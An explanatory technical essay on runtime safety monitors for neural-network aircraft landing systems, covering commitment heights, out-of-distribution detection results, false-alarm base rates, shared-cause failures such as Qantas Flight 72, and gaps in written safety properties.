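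Late in a landing, the aircraft is slow and low, and the natural fallback is to climb away and try again. On a typical 3-degree approach at 70 metres per second, the aircraft sinks at about 3.7 metres per second. If handing control to the fallback takes 1 second and the aircraft can then reduce its sink rate by 1 metre per second every second, it loses 3.7 + 3.7²/2 ≈ 10.5 metres before it stops sinking. If the handover starts below that height, the aircraft will touch the ground whatever the fallback does, which may be harmless on the runway but not beside it.

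The best response is to set a commitment height above this point. At that height, the monitor checks position, alignment and speed, and commands a climb if any is outside narrow limits. Below that height, the aircraft depends on the network.

More verification of the network would help here. The proof would have to cover only the last few seconds, and the check at the commitment height would keep the set of starting states small. Under these conditions, current tools have proved properties of systems with twelve state variables. A network that steers by camera would still be much harder to verify.

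If the network is the aircraft's only means of finding a runway, circling at a safe height is an incomplete fallback, because the aircraft must still land when its fuel runs low. A conventional landing system that worked everywhere the network does would solve this, but it would remove much of the reason for having the network. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) raise the same issue in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, about designs in which a conventional backup must be able to do the whole task.

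### Errors the monitor cannot measure

Suppose a neural network that locates the runway from camera images places it 10 metres too far to the left. The aircraft then flies smoothly towards the wrong spot, at a normal height, speed and attitude. A monitor could detect the error only if it had an independent source of position, because everything else it measures would be normal. Zheng and colleagues note that monitors cannot check some verified properties because those properties depend on hidden physical states, future behaviour or information unavailable in flight.

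Engineers therefore look for indirect signs of trouble. A common method is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from the training data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of check a prerequisite for guaranteeing a network's performance on new data.

A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the best possible score compares how likely the input is among unfamiliar inputs with how likely it is among familiar ones. Researchers can estimate both likelihoods from benchmark samples, but the unfamiliar inputs that matter most in flight are surprises, so nobody has samples of them.

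Results depend heavily on the type of input. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When sensor readings were noisy or missing, the best detector caught 95% of the faulty readings with a false-positive rate that rounds to zero. Images are much harder:

- Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images that belong to none of a classifier's categories. At a true-positive rate of 95%, no detector had a false-positive rate below 51%. In other words, a detector tuned to be right about 95% of one kind of image, familiar or unfamiliar, was wrong about at least half of the other kind.
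- *ICONIC-444* (2026) includes a task in which a classifier trained on almonds meets other foods. The best detector had a false-positive rate of 93% for rye flakes on the same measure, where guessing would give 95%. The paper warns that a detector can have a good average score and still do badly at strict thresholds.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a landing task. Their network had to find the runway in 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had not seen. By a strict standard of accuracy, it was wrong on 20.2% of them. The next table shows how three monitors performed, alone and together. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

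| Monitor | Errors caught (share of all images) | Correct results rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.2% |
| Are the aircraft's position and attitude within the design range? | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Are brightness, colour saturation, edges and variety of detail similar to the training images? | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Are the network's internal values similar to those from correct detections? | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
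| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught 41% of the errors. A pilot or autopilot using only the accepted results would still get a wrong one more than a sixth of the time. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of this kind reject too many correct results for safety-critical use.

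Two of the three monitors are themselves learned, because their limits come from the training images. The appearance monitor was inconsistent when the team degraded the images. With moderate blur, it rejected every image, including the 58% that the network got right. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors.

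A better reply is to check the network's output against known facts. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the known shape of the runway. Their network marks the four corners in the image and estimates how uncertain each position is. A conventional program then does the following:

1. Find the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four marked corners.
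2. Calculate where the corners should appear from there.
3. Reject the result if the marked and calculated corners differ by more than the stated uncertainties can explain.

Four corners provide eight numbers, while position and attitude need only six, which leaves two for the check. A satellite receiver uses its fifth satellite for the same kind of check. When the team simulated a 184-metre error in the position of the runway's far end, the check clearly separated the false results from the normal ones.

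The check on the four runway corners depends on the network's own estimates of uncertainty, which may be far too small for unfamiliar images. It also fails if all four corners are wrong in a consistent way. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, they fit perfectly, and the aircraft lines up with the wrong runway.

Formal verification would help little with errors like these, because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a runway. Better training and more representative tests would help more. A network that is wrong on a fifth of its images needs improving before any monitor can make it safe.

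### False alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if the fault it looks for is rare. Suppose a network develops a dangerous fault on one flight in 10,000. A monitor detects 95% of these faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal flights. In a million flights, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a fault | 95 | 5 |
| Flights without a fault | 9,999 | 989,901 |

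Only 95 of 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% of flights.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per flight is hard to achieve. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in a one-hour flight. If the checks were independent, it could raise only one false alarm in 3.6 million checks. The image detectors above have much higher false-alarm rates.

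Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the monitor acts. If each check independently gave a false alarm 1% of the time, three in a row would happen only once in a million. But consecutive images are so similar that false alarms tend to come in runs. The aircraft also loses height while the monitor waits. In the 20-degree dive from an earlier section, it would drop another 14 metres during two more checks at ten per second.

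Unnecessary handovers can be dangerous. Fenn and colleagues point out that unneeded corrective action may itself be a hazard. On Flight 72, for example, the computers corrected a flight path that had nothing wrong with it. If one in ten of the faults above would have led to an accident, and one handover in 1,000 causes one, the monitor would cause about as many accidents as it prevents, roughly ten of each in a million flights.

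False alarms also depend on how well engineers know the sensor or network errors. Valentin and colleagues found that their network was slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its stated uncertainties by about 20%. With two spare numbers and a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, leaving out this correction would raise the rate to about 4%.

Monitoring a physical limit is best where possible, because height and sink rate give a much clearer warning of a crash than an unusual image does. Where only an indirect sign is available, a mild first response, such as slowing down or alerting the pilot, makes false alarms less disruptive.

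More verification of the network would help only indirectly. A more reliable network has fewer faults, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false. But if engineers could prove the network is safe in some conditions, they could switch the monitor off there or make it less sensitive.

### Shared causes

Using several sensors does not help if the same event affects most of them. This happened in December 1991 on a test flight of the A340, the A330's sister aircraft. Two of the A340's three angle-of-attack sensors are close together on the right side of the fuselage, and the third is on the left. Both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong in the same way, so the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus redesigned the software in response, and the redesign introduced the 1.2-second pause that later caused the accident on Flight 72.

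A backup computer can also repeat a mistake. Each flight control computer on the A330 calculates its commands in two separate channels and compares the results. On Flight 72, the channels read the false data at slightly different moments, so their results differed and the first computer stopped controlling the elevators. But the other computers used the same algorithm and received data from the same faulty unit, and less than three minutes later one of them commanded a second pitch-down.

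A monitor that reads a neural network's internal values may also fail when the network does, because whatever distorts those values may distort the check. Dario and colleagues' third monitor, which works this way, caught about 20% of the network's errors on normal images. When the images had moderate random noise, the network was wrong on 60% of them and the monitor caught only 6% of the errors.

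*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists other ways a monitor can lose its independence. The main system and the monitor may both rely on GPS, or their sensors may perform poorly in the same situations. A monitor can also become out of date as sensors wear or the surroundings change. With a shared power supply, one electrical fault could disable the network, the monitor and the fallback together.

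Engineers can reduce these links by using sensors that work on different physical principles, separate computers and power supplies, and separately developed aircraft models. Brat and Pai's recommendations for NASA call for such independence. Some shared causes of failure will probably remain, so more evidence that the network rarely fails is valuable.

### Hazards missing from the written property

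The A330's software did what its designers had specified. They had required it to behave acceptably if one of the three angle-of-attack values kept rising or falling, but not if one spiked repeatedly.

Their safety assessment had included a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract. But it listed only one cause, two air data units being wrong at the same time, and put the probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated, undetected spikes as a possible failure. EASA told the investigators that an authority would not usually look closely at a design change like the one that introduced the pause.

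A monitor for the sinking aircraft could have a similar gap. The condition h ≥ w²/10 compares only height and sink rate. A network that flies level at 300 metres meets it, even while letting the speed fall towards a stall. When the wings stall, the aircraft drops and can't perform the pull-up that the condition assumes. Adding a minimum speed closes this gap, but ice on the wings raises the stall speed, so the aircraft could still stall above that minimum.

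A monitor can also receive incomplete information about its surroundings. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a perception system that omits a pedestrian from the description it passes on. Every later step can then be formally correct and still lead to a collision. On an aircraft, a monitor might approve a landing because the camera network failed to report a person on the pad.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers be able to trace each requirement in the specification to the tests and in-flight checks based on it, and that they revise the specification when tests or flights reveal new conditions. This is probably the best available reply, but it depends on the new conditions causing an incident or a near miss before they cause a crash.

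Proving that the network meets the same incomplete property would miss the same hazard. Flight tests and simulation can reveal it, because engineers watching a simulator would notice a stall even if nobody had written a requirement about it.

### Lost performance

A monitor can keep an aircraft safe but intervene so often that there is no point in having the network. With perfect measurements, instant handover and a light load, the aircraft's highest safe sink rate at a height of 90 metres is 30 metres per second. With the earlier allowances for delay, height error and a heavy load, it falls to 21 metres per second. On most flights the aircraft is lighter and the height reading more accurate than those allowances assume, so the monitor often intervenes when it doesn't need to.

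The performance lost to a cautious monitor matters most when engineers chose the network for how well it flies near the aircraft's limits, as in air combat or flight with a damaged wing. If they chose it to save memory, as with ACAS Xu, the loss may be very small.

Engineers can regain some performance by calculating separate recoverable sets for different conditions, as Jäger and colleagues did for their delivery robot. Fenn and colleagues object to a related idea from self-driving cars, in which the system accepts more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. They argue that this conflicts with a basic principle of aircraft design, which requires margins for unforeseen conditions. Small reductions in these margins can also add up over the years until operations are much riskier than the authority approved. The system must also correctly recognise the low-risk situation, which may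 require trusted perception.

These objections are much stronger for a judgement such as "the air is calm" or "no other aircraft is near" than for a quantity such as weight, which the crew knows before take-off and the monitor can use without a camera.

Verifying more of the network's behaviour could also recover some performance. In the 20-degree dive, the monitor had to act at 176 metres instead of 130 because the network might push the nose down during the handover. If engineers proved that the network never pushes the nose down in a steep dive near the ground, the monitor could wait until 130 metres. Current verifiers can often check this for a network with few inputs, because the property concerns single decisions.
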